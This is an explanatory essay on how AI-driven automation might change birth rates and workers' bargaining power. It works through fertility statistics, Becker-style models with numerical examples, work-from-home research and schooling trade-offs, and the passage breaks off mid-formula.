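# Automation, birth rates and the bargaining power of human labour

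## Birth rates, automation and bargaining power: the basic ideas

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people would otherwise do. With advanced AI, machines might one day do nearly all of it. That would affect both how many children people have and how much influence people hold over the employers and governments that depend on their work, two subjects that scholars have mostly studied separately. It raises the questions of whether people would have more or fewer children if work no longer paid, and whether the number of people would still matter to those in power.

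Low wages could raise or lower birth rates. A parent who earns little per hour loses little income by spending time with a child, which favours larger families, but that parent also has less money, and the child may grow up to earn nothing. A shortage of workers normally gives the remaining workers more bargaining power, but only while employers cannot replace them with something else. Working out these effects requires a few terms from demography and economics, and some arithmetic.

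### Measuring births

Most news reports on birth rates use the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through today's birth rates at every age. Statisticians calculate it by adding up this year's birth rates for women of each age, from 15 to the end of the childbearing years. No actual woman lives through those rates, since someone aged 20 in 2026 will turn 40 in 2046, when the rates may be quite different. Completed fertility, or cohort fertility, is the average number of children that women born in a given year actually have. It is a better guide to the size of the next generation, but it isn't known until decades later, when those women are past childbearing age.

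The two measures diverge when women change the timing of births. Suppose every woman eventually has two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year each year. Ten calendar years then contain only nine years' worth of births, so the total fertility rate is 1.8 while completed fertility stays at 2.0. Demographers call this a tempo effect, and the American figures for 2025 look like one. Black Enterprise's *U.S. Fertility Rates Hit Record Low In 2025* (2026) reports that the birth rate fell by about 4.4% among women aged 25 to 29 and rose by roughly 2.7% among those aged 30 to 34.

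When women postpone having children, annual birth rates fall temporarily, but this delay cannot explain the long decline. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, followed women by birth cohort instead of comparing calendar years. They found that where completed fertility has fallen low, it has not rebounded. More women have no children, and mothers have fewer each.

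Replacement level is the fertility rate at which a generation replaces itself, about 2.1 births per woman where child mortality is low. It is above two because boys slightly outnumber girls at birth and some girls die before they can have children. With 105 boys born for every 100 girls, a woman needs 2.05 births on average to have one daughter. If 2% of daughters die young, the figure rises to 2.05 / 0.98, or 2.09, and if 7% die young, it rises to 2.20. A poor country where more girls die young can therefore need noticeably more births per woman than a rich one to replace each generation.

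The fertility rate divided by the replacement level gives the size of each generation relative to the last. At a rate of 1.4 and a replacement level of 2.1, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before. After three generations, the generation size is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, or about 30%, of its starting level. If mothers give birth at 30 on average, this takes about 90 years.

Total population responds to changes in fertility more slowly than births do, because of population momentum. After fertility falls, the large generations born when it was high are still moving through their childbearing years. If fertility drops at once to 1.4 in a country with 50 old people, 75 adults and 100 children, then a generation later the 75 adults are old, and the 100 children are adults with 67 children. The total has risen from 225 to 242, even though fertility is far below replacement. It then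 falls to 211 after another generation and 141 after the next. A population can therefore keep growing for thirty years after births collapse. Similarly, a country that returned to replacement fertility after a long slump would keep shrinking for a while, because it would have so few potential parents.

### Where birth rates stand

For most of history, women had many children and lost many of them. Global Issues' *Humanity's Future* (2015) lists what large families provided in the countryside: labour, support in old age, and insurance against high child mortality. The demographic transition is the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, so the population grows quickly, and birth rates fall later. World fertility was about six births per woman in 1900, five in 1950 and a little above two today. The transition took generations in Europe, but Scientific American's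 *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* reports that Mexico went from seven children per woman in 1970 to around two in 2014. In the textbook version, births and deaths then settle into balance, but Mexico's rate kept falling and had reached 1.6 by 2023.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world fertility rate at 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The Week (2024) reported a US rate of 1.62, down from 2.12 in 2007. American births fell another 1% in 2025, to about 3.6 million, or 53.1 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. At that rate, a woman would have about 1.6 children over those thirty years. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) puts China's rate at or below one. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that South Korea's rate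 has risen two years in a row but is still only around 0.8.

If such rates held, and 2.1 were the replacement level everywhere, the generations would shrink as follows.

| Total fertility rate | Each generation compared with the last | After three generations | Country near this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 76% | 44% | United States |
| 1.4 | 67% | 30% | Iran |
| 1.0 | 48% | 11% | China |
| 0.8 | 38% | 6% | South Korea |

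These numbers leave out migration, which matters a great deal for the United States but hardly at all for China. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a different calculation for China, which had 7.92 million births in 2025. If births stayed at that level and everyone lived to about 79, the population would settle near 625 million, less than half of today's 1.4 billion. Births will almost certainly fall further, because the women who will be having children in the 2040s come from small cohorts.

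### Has the world already dropped below replacement?

The world's fertility rate has probably fallen below replacement level, according to *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026). A news summary, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, explains that they start from the UN's baseline rate of 2.23 for 2026 and correct it with newer birth statistics. Recent birth counts from Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, for instance, were lower than the UN had projected. The corrected rate is at most 2.19, just below the global replacement level, which they put at about 2.2 because many countries have higher child mortality than the rich world and some have a more lopsided ratio of boys to girls.

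The size of the correction looks reasonable. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The world has about 130 million births a year, so that shortfall alone is a little over 1% of the total, enough to lower 2.23 to about 2.20. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that official figures also overstate births in some African countries, which would make the true rate lower still. This is harder to check because the countries with the highest fertility have the poorest birth records.

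The exact year is uncertain because the gap between the estimate and the threshold is only a hundredth of a child, well within the error of the data. The two economists warn against treating 2026 as the year the threshold was crossed. Fernández-Villaverde had given 2023 in an earlier interview with Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

The quarrel with the UN over the date is also smaller than it sounds. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) has the world rate dropping below 2.1 around 2050, which seems a generation away from 2026. But 2.1 is the rich-country threshold. The UN expects a world rate of 2.2 in 2030, as the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level* points out, so against the higher threshold the UN's own path gets to the line within about four years of the rival estimate. (The world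 threshold will itself drift down towards 2.1 as fewer children die.)

The two sides disagree mainly about how fast the world rate will fall from here. It fell by 12% in the decade to 2023. At that pace it would pass 2.1 in about 2028, but the UN assumes that the decline will slow. Small differences in the assumed rate add up over decades. The UN's central projection is that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056 if current trends continue. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, separately forecasts a world rate of around 1.8 in 2050 (quoted in BioEdge, 2026), which is also well below the UN's path.

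The best evidence against a slowdown comes from a statistical model that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted to 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023. The model splits each country's fertility history into a component common to all countries and the country's own trend. The common component peaked in 1978 and has declined since. The country trends now drive the fall. Of the 236, 219 point downwards, and none shows signs of levelling off. The steepest declines are in low- and middle-income countries, which forecasters had relied on to hold the average up. In 2025 the fertility rate was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran, all lower than in the United States.

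A model of this kind describes a decline without explaining it, and the decline may still level off. But there is some reason to expect large changes in fertility, because children come in whole numbers. If half the women in a cohort have one child fewer than they would have had, the cohort's fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that anything in an economy pushes the rate back up to 2.1. They suggest, speculatively, that modern life makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have no children. They add that AI could change the outlook, but don't elaborate.

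### Kinds of automation

How AI might change workers' bargaining power depends on how it affects the value of their work. Some machines assist people. A spreadsheet that adds up the columns lets a bookkeeper take on more clients, so an hour of her time is worth more. Other machines replace people in some of their tasks. A self-checkout till scans the shopping and takes the money, but the shop keeps staff to fill shelves and help customers whose barcodes won't scan. Those workers may end up better or worse off, depending on what the remaining tasks are worth and how many other people can do them. The two cases can be hard to separate in practice, because software that assists one bookkeeper may be the reason a firm no longer employs three.

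Full automation is a state in which machines can do all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Cost is part of the definition because a robot that can clean a hotel room, but costs more per room than a cleaner, displaces nobody. Under full automation, a person could still find work by charging less than the machine costs, but that wage might not cover food and rent.

As of late 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. This goes well beyond assisting people with computer work, but it is still far from fully automating it.

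### Labour's share and labour's leverage

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, rather than to the owners of capital or land. A bakery might have $100,000 a year left after paying for flour and electricity, and pay $60,000 of that to its staff, a labour share of 60%. If the owner buys a better oven, the bakery might then have $200,000 left and pay the staff $80,000. The staff earn a third more, but the labour share has dropped to 40% because the owner gets $80,000 of the extra $100,000. The labour share can therefore fall while pay rises, as long as total income rises faster.

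Some economists use this share to represent AI in their models. In *The Global Transition*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) treat automation as growth in capital's share of income. That growth runs at four times its recent speed until 2050 in one scenario and at ten times in another, which they call transformative. Suppose, for illustration, that labour's share starts at 60% and that capital has been gaining a tenth of a percentage point a year. By 2050 labour would have 57.6% at the old speed, about 50% at four times that speed and 36% at ten times. Even the fastest path leaves workers with more than a third of income in 2050, well short of a world in which work no longer pays.

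Bargaining power is the share of a joint gain that a party can secure because its withdrawal would hurt the other side. Suppose a restaurant clears $500 a night with its cook, before paying her. Without her, it can serve cold plates and clear $100. She could earn $150 elsewhere. If each side gets what it could make alone and they split the remaining $250 evenly, she earns $275, or 55% of the total. Now the owner installs a machine that lets the restaurant clear $300 without her. Only $50 remains to split, so her pay drops to $175. She cooks as well as before and the restaurant takes in as much, but the owner has less to lose if she leaves. If the machine let the restaurant clear $350 without her, there would be no gain left to split.

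Governments are in the same position as the owner when they need people to pay taxes, serve in the army or follow the rules. The political leverage of labour is the influence people have over rulers because of this need, and it too depends on what the rulers could manage without them. Birth rates affect bargaining power by changing how scarce workers are. If half the town's cooks retire and nobody replaces them, the rest can ask for more money, as long as the restaurants need cooks. Once every kitchen has a machine that clears $350 a night, being scarce no longer gives the cooks bargaining power.

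## What parents' time is worth

A machine that can do a cook's job weakens her bargaining position with the restaurant owner and changes how much pay she gives up to spend an afternoon with her toddler. While the restaurant pays her $25 an hour, four hours at home cost her $100 in wages, but once nobody will pay for those hours, she gives up no wages by staying home.

In 1960, the economist Gary Becker applied this kind of reasoning to birth rates by treating the number of children as something parents choose within a budget. A higher wage lets parents afford more children, which economists call the income effect. It also makes their time more expensive, which discourages them from having children, and this is called the substitution effect. A falling wage reverses both effects. Theory alone doesn't settle which is larger, so a numerical example helps.

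### A worked example

Suppose a parent's satisfaction is

ln c + g ln n

where c is spending on everything except the children, n is the number of children, and g is how much the parent cares about children compared with other spending. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar, or child, adds less satisfaction than the one before. Every child costs p in goods, such as food and a larger flat, and takes up a fraction t of the parent's time. The wage w is what the parent would earn by working all of that time, and y is unearned income. The parent works whenever the children leave time for it, so

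c + pn = w(1 − tn) + y

and moving the lost earnings to the left-hand side gives

c + (p + tw)n = w + y.

The full price of a child is therefore p + tw, goods plus lost pay. To find the best number of children, replace c in the first expression with w + y − (p + tw)n and set the derivative with respect to n to zero. After some rearranging,

n = [g/(1+g)] × (w + y)/(p + tw).

The parent spends a fixed fraction of potential income on children, so the number of children is that amount divided by the full price of each child.

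Take g = 0.5, so the fraction is one third, and measure money in thousands of dollars a year. Let the wage be 60 with no unearned income, the goods cost 6, and the time cost 15% of the parent's time. A child then costs 6 in goods and 9 in lost pay, 15 altogether. A third of 60 is 20, which buys 1.33 children. (No one has a third of a child, so read this as an average over many such parents.)

Now let the wage fall to zero. Each child costs only 6, and the outcome depends on what income replaces the wage.

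| Wage | Unearned income | Full price of a child | Children | Other spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 15 | 1.33 | 40 |
| 0 | 15 | 6 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 0 | 24 | 6 | 1.33 | 16 |
| 0 | 60 | 6 | 3.33 | 40 |

With an income of 15, the parent has fewer children than before, even though each child now costs less. With 60, the parent spends as much on other things as when working and has two and a half times as many children. Whether births rise or fall depends on how much income replaces the wage. The break-even income is 24, or 40% of the old full-time wage, because goods made up 40% of the full price of a child. The larger the share of goods in that price, the more income it takes to keep births from falling. If the goods cost were 12 instead of 6, the break-even income would be about 34.

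A parent on 24 has as many children as before but spends 16 instead of 40 on everything else. Steady birth rates could therefore accompany a large fall in living standards.

### Why richer parents have had fewer children

With no unearned income, this version of the model does not fit the historical data. If the wage doubles from 60 to 120, the number of children rises from 1.33 to 1.67. But *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* (Hannusch and Yum, 2026) reproduces census figures for seven American cohorts from 1828 to 1948, and within each cohort richer households had fewer children.

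Hannusch and Yum's simple version of Becker's model leaves out the goods cost of children. The wage then doesn't affect the number of children, because a parent who earns twice as much also gives up twice as much income for the time each child takes. With the numbers above, a parent has 2.22 children at any wage. To make births fall as wages rise, they add an amount of consumption that doesn't depend on the wage. They call it subsistence consumption, but it has the same mathematical effect as unearned income. If this amount is 12, the parent has 3.56 children at a wage of 20, 2.67 at 60 and 2.44 at 120.

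That curve is unrealistic at a wage of zero, where it implies that parents spend all their time raising six or seven children and set nothing aside to feed them. When the goods cost is included again, a higher wage reduces births only if unearned income is above p/t, which is 40 in the example. Below that, parents are short of money more than time, so a pay cut means fewer children.

The historical pattern also has exceptions. Fertility rises with family income in South Korea and among the very richest American households. Hannusch and Yum cite research that attributes the American exception to paid childcare. A surgeon who hires a nanny pays the nanny's wage however much she earns herself, so a pay rise gives her more money without making that childcare more expensive. Cheap automated childcare could in principle do the same for parents with lower incomes.

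### Time off is worth something too

The main objection to the worked example is that it treats an unpaid hour as worthless. A parent without a job can still sleep late, see friends or learn the piano, and a baby makes all three harder. Even when parents have no wages to lose, raising children still takes leisure time that they value.

To include this, add the logarithm of leisure to the parent's satisfaction, with a weight of 1, the same as other spending. With the wage of 60 and no unearned income, the parent now has 0.80 children, works 48% of the time and earns 28.8. Then take the wage away and provide an unearned income of 30, close to what the parent was earning. There is no longer a neat formula, but the best n solves

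0.5/n = 6/(30 − 6n) + 0.15/(1 − 0.15n)

which gives about 1.14. The left side is the benefit of slightly more children. On the right are the spending and the leisure that the parent gives up for them.

When the parent loses the job but keeps the income, births still rise by about 40%, though by much less than they would if time were free. Judging by the trade-offs this parent makes, a full year of time is worth about 28, compared with 60 when the job existed. The time cost of a child drops from 9 to about 4, and the full price from 15 to about 10. The break-even income is also a larger share of former earnings. The parent needs 18, or about 63% of former earnings, to keep having 0.80 children, compared with 24 out of 48, or half, in the version without leisure.

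Much depends on how strongly people care about leisure. If its weight is 2, the jobless parent with an income of 30 has only about 0.85 children and values a year of time at 57, nearly the old wage. A parent who had always cared this much about leisure would have had just 0.57 children while working, so losing the job would still raise births. The increase nearly vanishes only if people come to care more about leisure as work disappears, perhaps because better entertainment competes with parenthood. In that case, the parent goes from 0.80 children to 0.85.

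### When AI sets both wages and dividends

In these examples, the wage and the unearned income can be set to any values. In an actual economy, both come from production, and AI would change them together. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models a whole economy in which this happens.

Workers in the model choose how much to spend, how much to save for retirement and how many children to have. Each child takes 19.5% of a worker's time but requires no spending on goods. The time figure is chosen so that households have two children. Firms combine labour with ordinary capital and a separate stock of AI capital. Workers own the firms and receive dividends from them. Everything in the model, including interest rates, adjusts together.

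In Wabenga Yango's model, a 1% rise in AI productivity raises the return on AI capital by about 0.43%, output by 0.11% and the wage by only 0.027%. People work slightly less and have very slightly more children, which Wabenga Yango attributes to the income effect outweighing the higher cost of parents' time. Longer life expectancy affects births much more. A 1% increase in the chance of surviving into retirement lowers fertility by about 0.2%, because workers save more for old age.

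These are responses to a small improvement in AI that then shrinks by 15% each period. Computing power and software have been changing on a much larger scale. Wabenga Yango cites an estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Results calculated for a small, temporary improvement may not apply to growth like that.

AI's effect on wages depends on how easily firms can swap workers for AI, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 2, the value in the main calculations, a 1% rise in the wage relative to the price of AI leads firms to use 2% more AI per hour of labour. More AI raises the wage by making each worker more productive and lowers it by taking over some of the workers' tasks. If the AI stock grows by 10% while ordinary capital and working hours stay the same, the productivity effect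 adds 1.38% to the wage and the displacement effect takes away 1.03%. The wage therefore rises by 0.35%, while labour's share of income falls by about 1%. The displacement effect grows with the elasticity. It cancels out the productivity effect at an elasticity of about 3.03, and above that, more AI lowers wages.

Wabenga Yango regards elasticities that high as implausible. Most past estimates of how readily firms substitute capital for labour lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and even those that economists use to explain the falling labour share reach only about 1.3. But these estimates come from firms choosing between workers and the equipment of their day, much of which needed workers to run it. Wabenga Yango acknowledges that there are few direct estimates for AI. Under full automation, a firm could replace any worker with a machine, which corresponds to an elasticity far above 3, the case that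 the paper sets aside as extreme. The older estimates are some evidence that the economy was far from full automation when the data were gathered, but they are a poor guide to whether it will stay that way.

The paper's abstract and conclusion add that past the same threshold the effect on births reverses too. This doesn't follow from the model's own solution, in which the number of children is proportional to

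(w + d)/w = 1 + d/w

where d is dividends. A higher wage on its own can't raise births here. They rise when dividends grow faster than wages, which is also the condition in the paper's appendix. If AI pushes wages down, births fall only if dividends fall even faster. Suppose the wage drops from 60 to 45 while dividends rise from 12 to 15. The ratio goes from 1.2 to 1.33, so births increase by 11%. The paper's simulations don't show a clear reversal either: its account of them has the fertility increase shrinking as the elasticity rises, until it is negligible.

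The formula also overstates families' ability to afford children. The model assumes that children need no goods, so their cost falls without limit as the wage falls. It therefore has no equivalent of the parent in the table who is left with an income of 15. It also leaves out people who own no shares. A household that loses its wage and receives no dividends has nothing to raise children on, whatever happens to the average household.

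### What happened when people worked from home

Nobody has yet observed a whole society whose work has lost its value. But after the pandemic, millions of people kept working from home for part of the week. Many parents now give up less time to raise children, without losing pay, because they commute less and can fetch a child from nursery more easily. If the time children take up deters people from having them, people who work from home should be having more.

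*Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) tests for a link between the two in three ways. It begins with surveys that asked people in 38 countries how many children they had and how many more they planned. After adjusting for demographic and employment differences, the total was 0.32 children per woman higher where both partners worked from home at least one day a week than where neither did. In a larger American survey, the gap was 0.47.

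Couples who want children may look for jobs they can do from home, in which case the jobs would not be causing the births. In a March 2026 version of the same paper, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026) also describe a mixed case, in which people have a child because they know they could later move to a more flexible job. A comparison of couples can't separate these explanations. The estimated gap also varies between versions of the paper. In the version published by the Asian Development Bank, Aksoy and colleagues put it at 0.2 children worldwide and 0.18 in the United States.

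In the second approach, Davis and colleagues asked American workers how a lasting change in their working arrangements would affect their plans. Women aged 20 to 39 said that gaining the option to work from home would raise the number of children they planned by 0.15, and that losing it would lower the number by 0.10. Comparing each woman with herself avoids the problem that women who want more children may choose different jobs. The weakness is that respondents don't have to act on the plans they state.

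The third approach used actual births. The pandemic made home working much more common in some occupations and states than in others, which few people could have foreseen when they chose a career. Among women who were 25 to 40 in 2019, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of job adverts offering home working was associated with a 4.5% rise in the yearly birth rate. If the relationship is causal, the lasting increase in home working produced 68,000 extra American births in 2024, a little under 2% of the total. In the March version, Aksoy and colleagues had suggested 200,000 or more, based on the survey comparisons. The economist Emily Oster noted that the March version's case for causation was not iron-clad. The lower figure is better supported because it rests on changes over time, but it could still partly reflect selection.

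The birth data and the stated plans may be consistent, because job adverts understate how many people work from home. In the March version, the average woman aged 30 to 45 was in an occupation where about 9% of adverts offered home working, while about 45% of working women aged 20 to 45 in the United States, Britain and Canada worked from home at least one day a week. A ten-point rise in adverts offering it may therefore go with something like half the women in an occupation gaining the option. A 4.5% rise in births across the whole group would then require about 9% more births among those women, rather than the 45% required if only one in ten gained the option. The stated plans imply a similar increase, since an extra 0.15 children is about 9% of the American fertility rate of 1.6.

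An effect of that size is plausible. For parents to have 9% more children in the first worked example, each child has to take about 13% of a parent's time instead of 15%. In a 40-hour week, that saves 50 minutes per child, which is less than many people save by skipping one commute.

Some of the increase may come from women having children earlier rather than having more. A separate American study by Lu, Zang and Musick, which Aksoy and colleagues cite, found that remote work mainly increased second and later births. That could mean larger families, or the same number of children born sooner. Evidence from East Asia is mixed. An experiment in Singapore found that flexible work made young unmarried people want more children, but a Japanese study found no statistically significant rise in pregnancies among women in occupations where working from home is common.

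Parents don't put all the time they save into children. *Remote Work and Women's Labor Supply*, a 2025 paper on American couples with children, estimates that when husbands' occupations shifted towards home working, their wives' earnings rose by about 5%. The wives also worked around half an hour more per week and were less likely to be part-time. Some of these women used the time freed at home for paid work because they could still earn a wage. If there were no wages to earn, that time would have to go to children or leisure.

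Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, expects AI to make remote work more common but considers the effect on births ambiguous. Employers can use the same software that lets a mother work from home to schedule and monitor her at any hour. As long as employers still want parents' time, AI could add to the pressure on it.

The home-working studies support one half of Becker's account, that people have more children when children take less time from other things. Because the people in these studies kept their salaries, the studies don't show how parents respond to losing a salary. Windfalls and transfers provide better evidence on the effect of income.

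### Handing over the housework

The remaining way to reduce the time that raising children takes is to have machines do some of the work at home. Washing machines and other appliances greatly reduced the time women spent on housework in the twentieth century, and Adserà cites research crediting them with helping women into paid jobs. According to Hannusch and Yum, economists have also used these appliances to explain the mid-century baby boom. The time saved could go to either paid work or children, so appliances are a poor basis for predicting whether births will rise or fall.

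Few estimates exist of how much more household work machines could take over. For *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on each of 17 household tasks could be automated within five and ten years. The experts then saw one another's answers and reasons, and most revised their own estimates.

The experts' average estimate for ten years ahead was 39%. Housework averaged 44% and care 28%. Among individual tasks, grocery shopping had the highest estimate, at 59%, and the physical care of children the lowest, at 21%. Individual experts' averages across all the tasks ranged from 9% to 72%. The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, before the current generation of AI systems, so their estimates are more useful for comparing tasks than for predicting when automation will happen.

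The gap between housework and childcare matters for births because automating housework saves time for people with and without children. A robot that mops the floor reduces the time a child takes only by the extra mopping that child creates. Most of the tasks that come with a baby are ones the experts expected machines to do worst.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues had asked them to consider only what was technically feasible, but most of their reasons for this had little to do with technology. Many wrote about whether parents would accept automated childcare, how it would affect the child's development, and privacy. One thought childcare would be the last thing society let machines do. These objections would still apply under full automation. Many parents also want to spend time with their children and would not count all of those hours as a cost.

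If free machines took over 21% of the time a child requires, the number of children in the first worked example, with a wage of 60, would rise from 1.33 to 1.53. If the machines cost $1,000 a year per child, it would rise to 1.42, and at about $1,900 it would not rise at all.

The effect is weaker for parents without wages. In the version with leisure, free machines would raise births by 14% for the parent with a job, from 0.80 to 0.92, and by about 9% for the parent living on an unearned income of 30, from 1.14 to 1.24. Childcare machines raise births most among people whose time is worth a lot, and full automation would leave fewer people in that position.

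## What children are expected to earn, and the cost of schooling them

Besides looking after a child, parents pay for schools, tutors and years of support, and how much they pay depends partly on what they think the child will do as an adult. If AI changes what an education is worth, it could change the cost of raising a child even for parents whose own jobs are safe.

The quantity-quality trade-off is the choice between having more children and spending more on each one. "Quality" is an unlovely word for a child's schooling, health and later earnings. Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, wrote the family's budget as

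I = πnq + other spending

where I is income, n is the number of children, q is the quality of each, and π is the price of one unit of quality for one child. Because n multiplies q, an extra child costs πq and an extra unit of quality costs πn. A couple who spend $10,000 a year on each of two children would pay $10,000 for a third, or $2,000 to spend $1,000 more on each. If they had chosen to spend $20,000 on each, a third child would cost $20,000.

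This creates a feedback loop. When parents decide to spend more per child, another child becomes more expensive, so they have fewer. With fewer children, it costs less to raise spending on each, so they raise it again. A small change in the payoff from schooling can therefore have a large effect on family size. The feedback also gives a reason, apart from the value of parents' time, why richer couples have often had fewer children. They choose better schools, which raises the price of each additional child.

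### Why births fell as countries industrialised

Births in Europe fell as incomes rose, but *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) attributes the fall to the pace of technological change. The paper builds on an argument by the economist Theodore Schultz. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children can learn what they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. When methods keep changing, parents' knowledge goes out of date, and people who can work out how to use something new earn more.

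In Galor and Weil's model, parents with enough income to live on spend a fixed fraction γ of their time on children. Each child takes a fraction τ of that time without any schooling, plus a further fraction σ for each unit of education e. The number of children is then

n = γ/(τ + σe).

Suppose parents spend 30% of their time on children, an unschooled child takes 10% of their time, and each year of schooling adds 1 percentage point. They have three children if none are schooled, two if each gets five years of schooling, or one and a half if each gets ten. As in the simple version of Becker's model, the parents' own wage doesn't affect how many children they have.

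In this account, technology improves so slowly for most of history that schooling isn't worth the time. Any extra income lets poor families raise more children, so the population grows and income per person falls back to where it was. But a larger population has more ideas, so technology gradually improves faster. Once it improves fast enough, schooling becomes worthwhile. Educated workers then speed up progress further, which makes schooling more valuable. At first, families are poor enough that higher incomes lead to more births. Once they have enough to live on, that effect stops, and more schooling means fewer children.

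The English figures broadly fit. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Yearly births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in England fell by 29%, from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the 1900s. However, schooling had already more than doubled by the time fertility peaked in 1871. Galor and Weil can explain the delay by rising incomes, but a theory that allows births to go up or down as schooling rises is hard to test on one country's history.

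### Better tests

A sharper test needs something that makes schooling more valuable and changes little else, and the campaign against hookworm in the American South around 1910 came close. Hookworm is an intestinal parasite that leaves children anaemic and tired but rarely kills them, so treatment helped children learn without greatly changing how many survived. It made the most difference where infection had been common.

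School attendance and literacy rose, and according to *Chronic Disease Burden and the Interaction of Education, Fertility and Growth*, births fell. A drop in the infection rate from 40% to 20% was associated with a fall in fertility equal to about 40% of the decline then under way in the South. Healthy children are also easier to raise, which on its own should have encouraged larger families, so the fall is fairly strong evidence for the trade-off. It is not conclusive, because healthier mothers may also have been able to earn more.

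Other researchers have studied the trade-off from the opposite direction by asking whether an unplanned extra child reduces the education of the others. Twins offer a natural experiment because parents who wanted one more child get two. In a 2005 study using records covering Norway's whole population, the economists Sandra Black, Paul Devereux and Kjell Salvanes found that children from larger families had less education. But the effect of family size became negligible when the economists accounted for birth order or used twin births to isolate it.

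Norwegian taxpayers cover most of the cost of schools and universities, so a new sibling there takes little away from the other children. That might be different where parents pay for tutors. But in *My Moment with Gary Becker*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues more generally that the trade-off between how many children parents have and how well each turns out is often illusory. Research on heredity suggests that parents have less influence on this than they think.

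Even if Caplan is right about children, the trade-off could still explain births, because parents decide how many children to have based on what they believe schooling will do. If they wrongly believe that each child needs $20,000 a year, they will have as few children as if it were true. The twin studies measure what happens to children after an unexpected birth, while the hookworm study measures how parents respond when schooling becomes more useful. The hookworm result is therefore more relevant to predicting births, although it comes from a single region more than a century ago.

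### If schooling stops paying

If a higher return to schooling reduces births, a lower return should increase them. Hannusch and Yum give a simple model that can be used to estimate by how much. A child's prospects are

q = a + δs

where s is what the parents spend on schooling, a is the child's prospects without it, and δ is the return, or how much each unit of spending adds. Parents care about the logarithms of their other spending, the number of children and each child's prospects.

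Take a parent with a wage of $60,000 who gives up $9,000 of pay for each child and has no other costs except schooling. Let the weights on other spending, number and prospects be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In thousands of dollars, the parent's best choices are

s = 4.5 − 1.5a/δ and n = 20/(9 + s)

with s set to zero if the formula makes it negative. The table measures prospects in arbitrary points.

| Prospects without schooling (a) | Points added per $1,000 of schooling (δ) | Schooling per child | Children |
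|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $3,000 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5 | $1,500 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 3 | $0 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 5 | $3,000 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 10 | $3,750 | 1.57 |

When $1,000 of schooling adds only 3 points instead of 10, the parent stops paying for it and has a third more children. A further fall in the return would not increase the number of children in this example, because schooling was only a quarter of the cost of a child and each child still costs the parent $9,000 in lost pay.

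Halving the prospects of both schooled and unschooled children does not change the parent's choice, which depends only on the ratio of a to δ. The same is true in Galor and Weil's model, where halving the wage that all children will earn makes every possible family half as attractive, so the best choice stays the same. Full automation would reduce the value of both educated and uneducated work. The prediction that it would lead to larger families therefore requires the further assumption that children have prospects their parents care about, such as health, friendships or a guaranteed income, that depend on neither schooling nor wages.

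Before that point, the effect depends on which kinds of work AI takes over first. If it mainly replaces people with little education, schooling becomes more important and births fall, as in the last row of the table. Tran (2023), in *Fertility, Innovation, and Technological Spillovers in An Endogenous Growth Model*, reaches a similar result with a model of a whole economy, fitted to Japan from 1975. In the model, new machines raise the pay of skilled workers first, and parents have to spend more on education as the machines improve, so they have fewer children. But Tran assumes that machines work alongside skilled people, so the model can't show what happens when machines replace them.

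Adserà also expects AI to favour the highly educated, but notes that many of their jobs are highly exposed to it. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing in The Free Press, expects the financial return to being human to rise as populations shrink and AI systems multiply, especially in jobs that involve handling physical things. If people could learn those jobs without much schooling, the table would imply larger families. None of these forecasts is based on a measured effect of AI on family size.

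Training could also lose value while experienced workers remain in demand. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model careers in which people learn on the job as juniors. Automating the junior jobs shifts earnings to later in life, which makes them worth less today. At an interest rate of 4%, $100,000 received in twenty years is worth about $46,000 now. Fewer people then choose careers that depend on experience, and if the automation saves little money, the economy produces less. The model doesn't cover births, but if parents support trainees through the years without pay, children would become more expensive as their training became less rewarding.

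Galor and Weil recognised that technology can also reduce the need for skill, and said this would weaken the effect they described. But in their theory, education helps people adapt, so rapid progress in AI could make schooling more valuable, as long as educated people learn new tasks before machines can do them.

### Schooling as a contest

So far, schooling has been a way to make children more productive, but it also ranks them against one another. A degree can win someone a job by placing them ahead of other applicants, even if they learned nothing they will use. So parents might respond to a shortage of good jobs by spending more on each child's schooling.

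Suppose a good job is worth V more over a lifetime than the alternative, and a share p of children will get one. If a family that spends 1% more than the others improves its child's odds by 1%, each family keeps raising its spending until it reaches

V × p × (1 − p).

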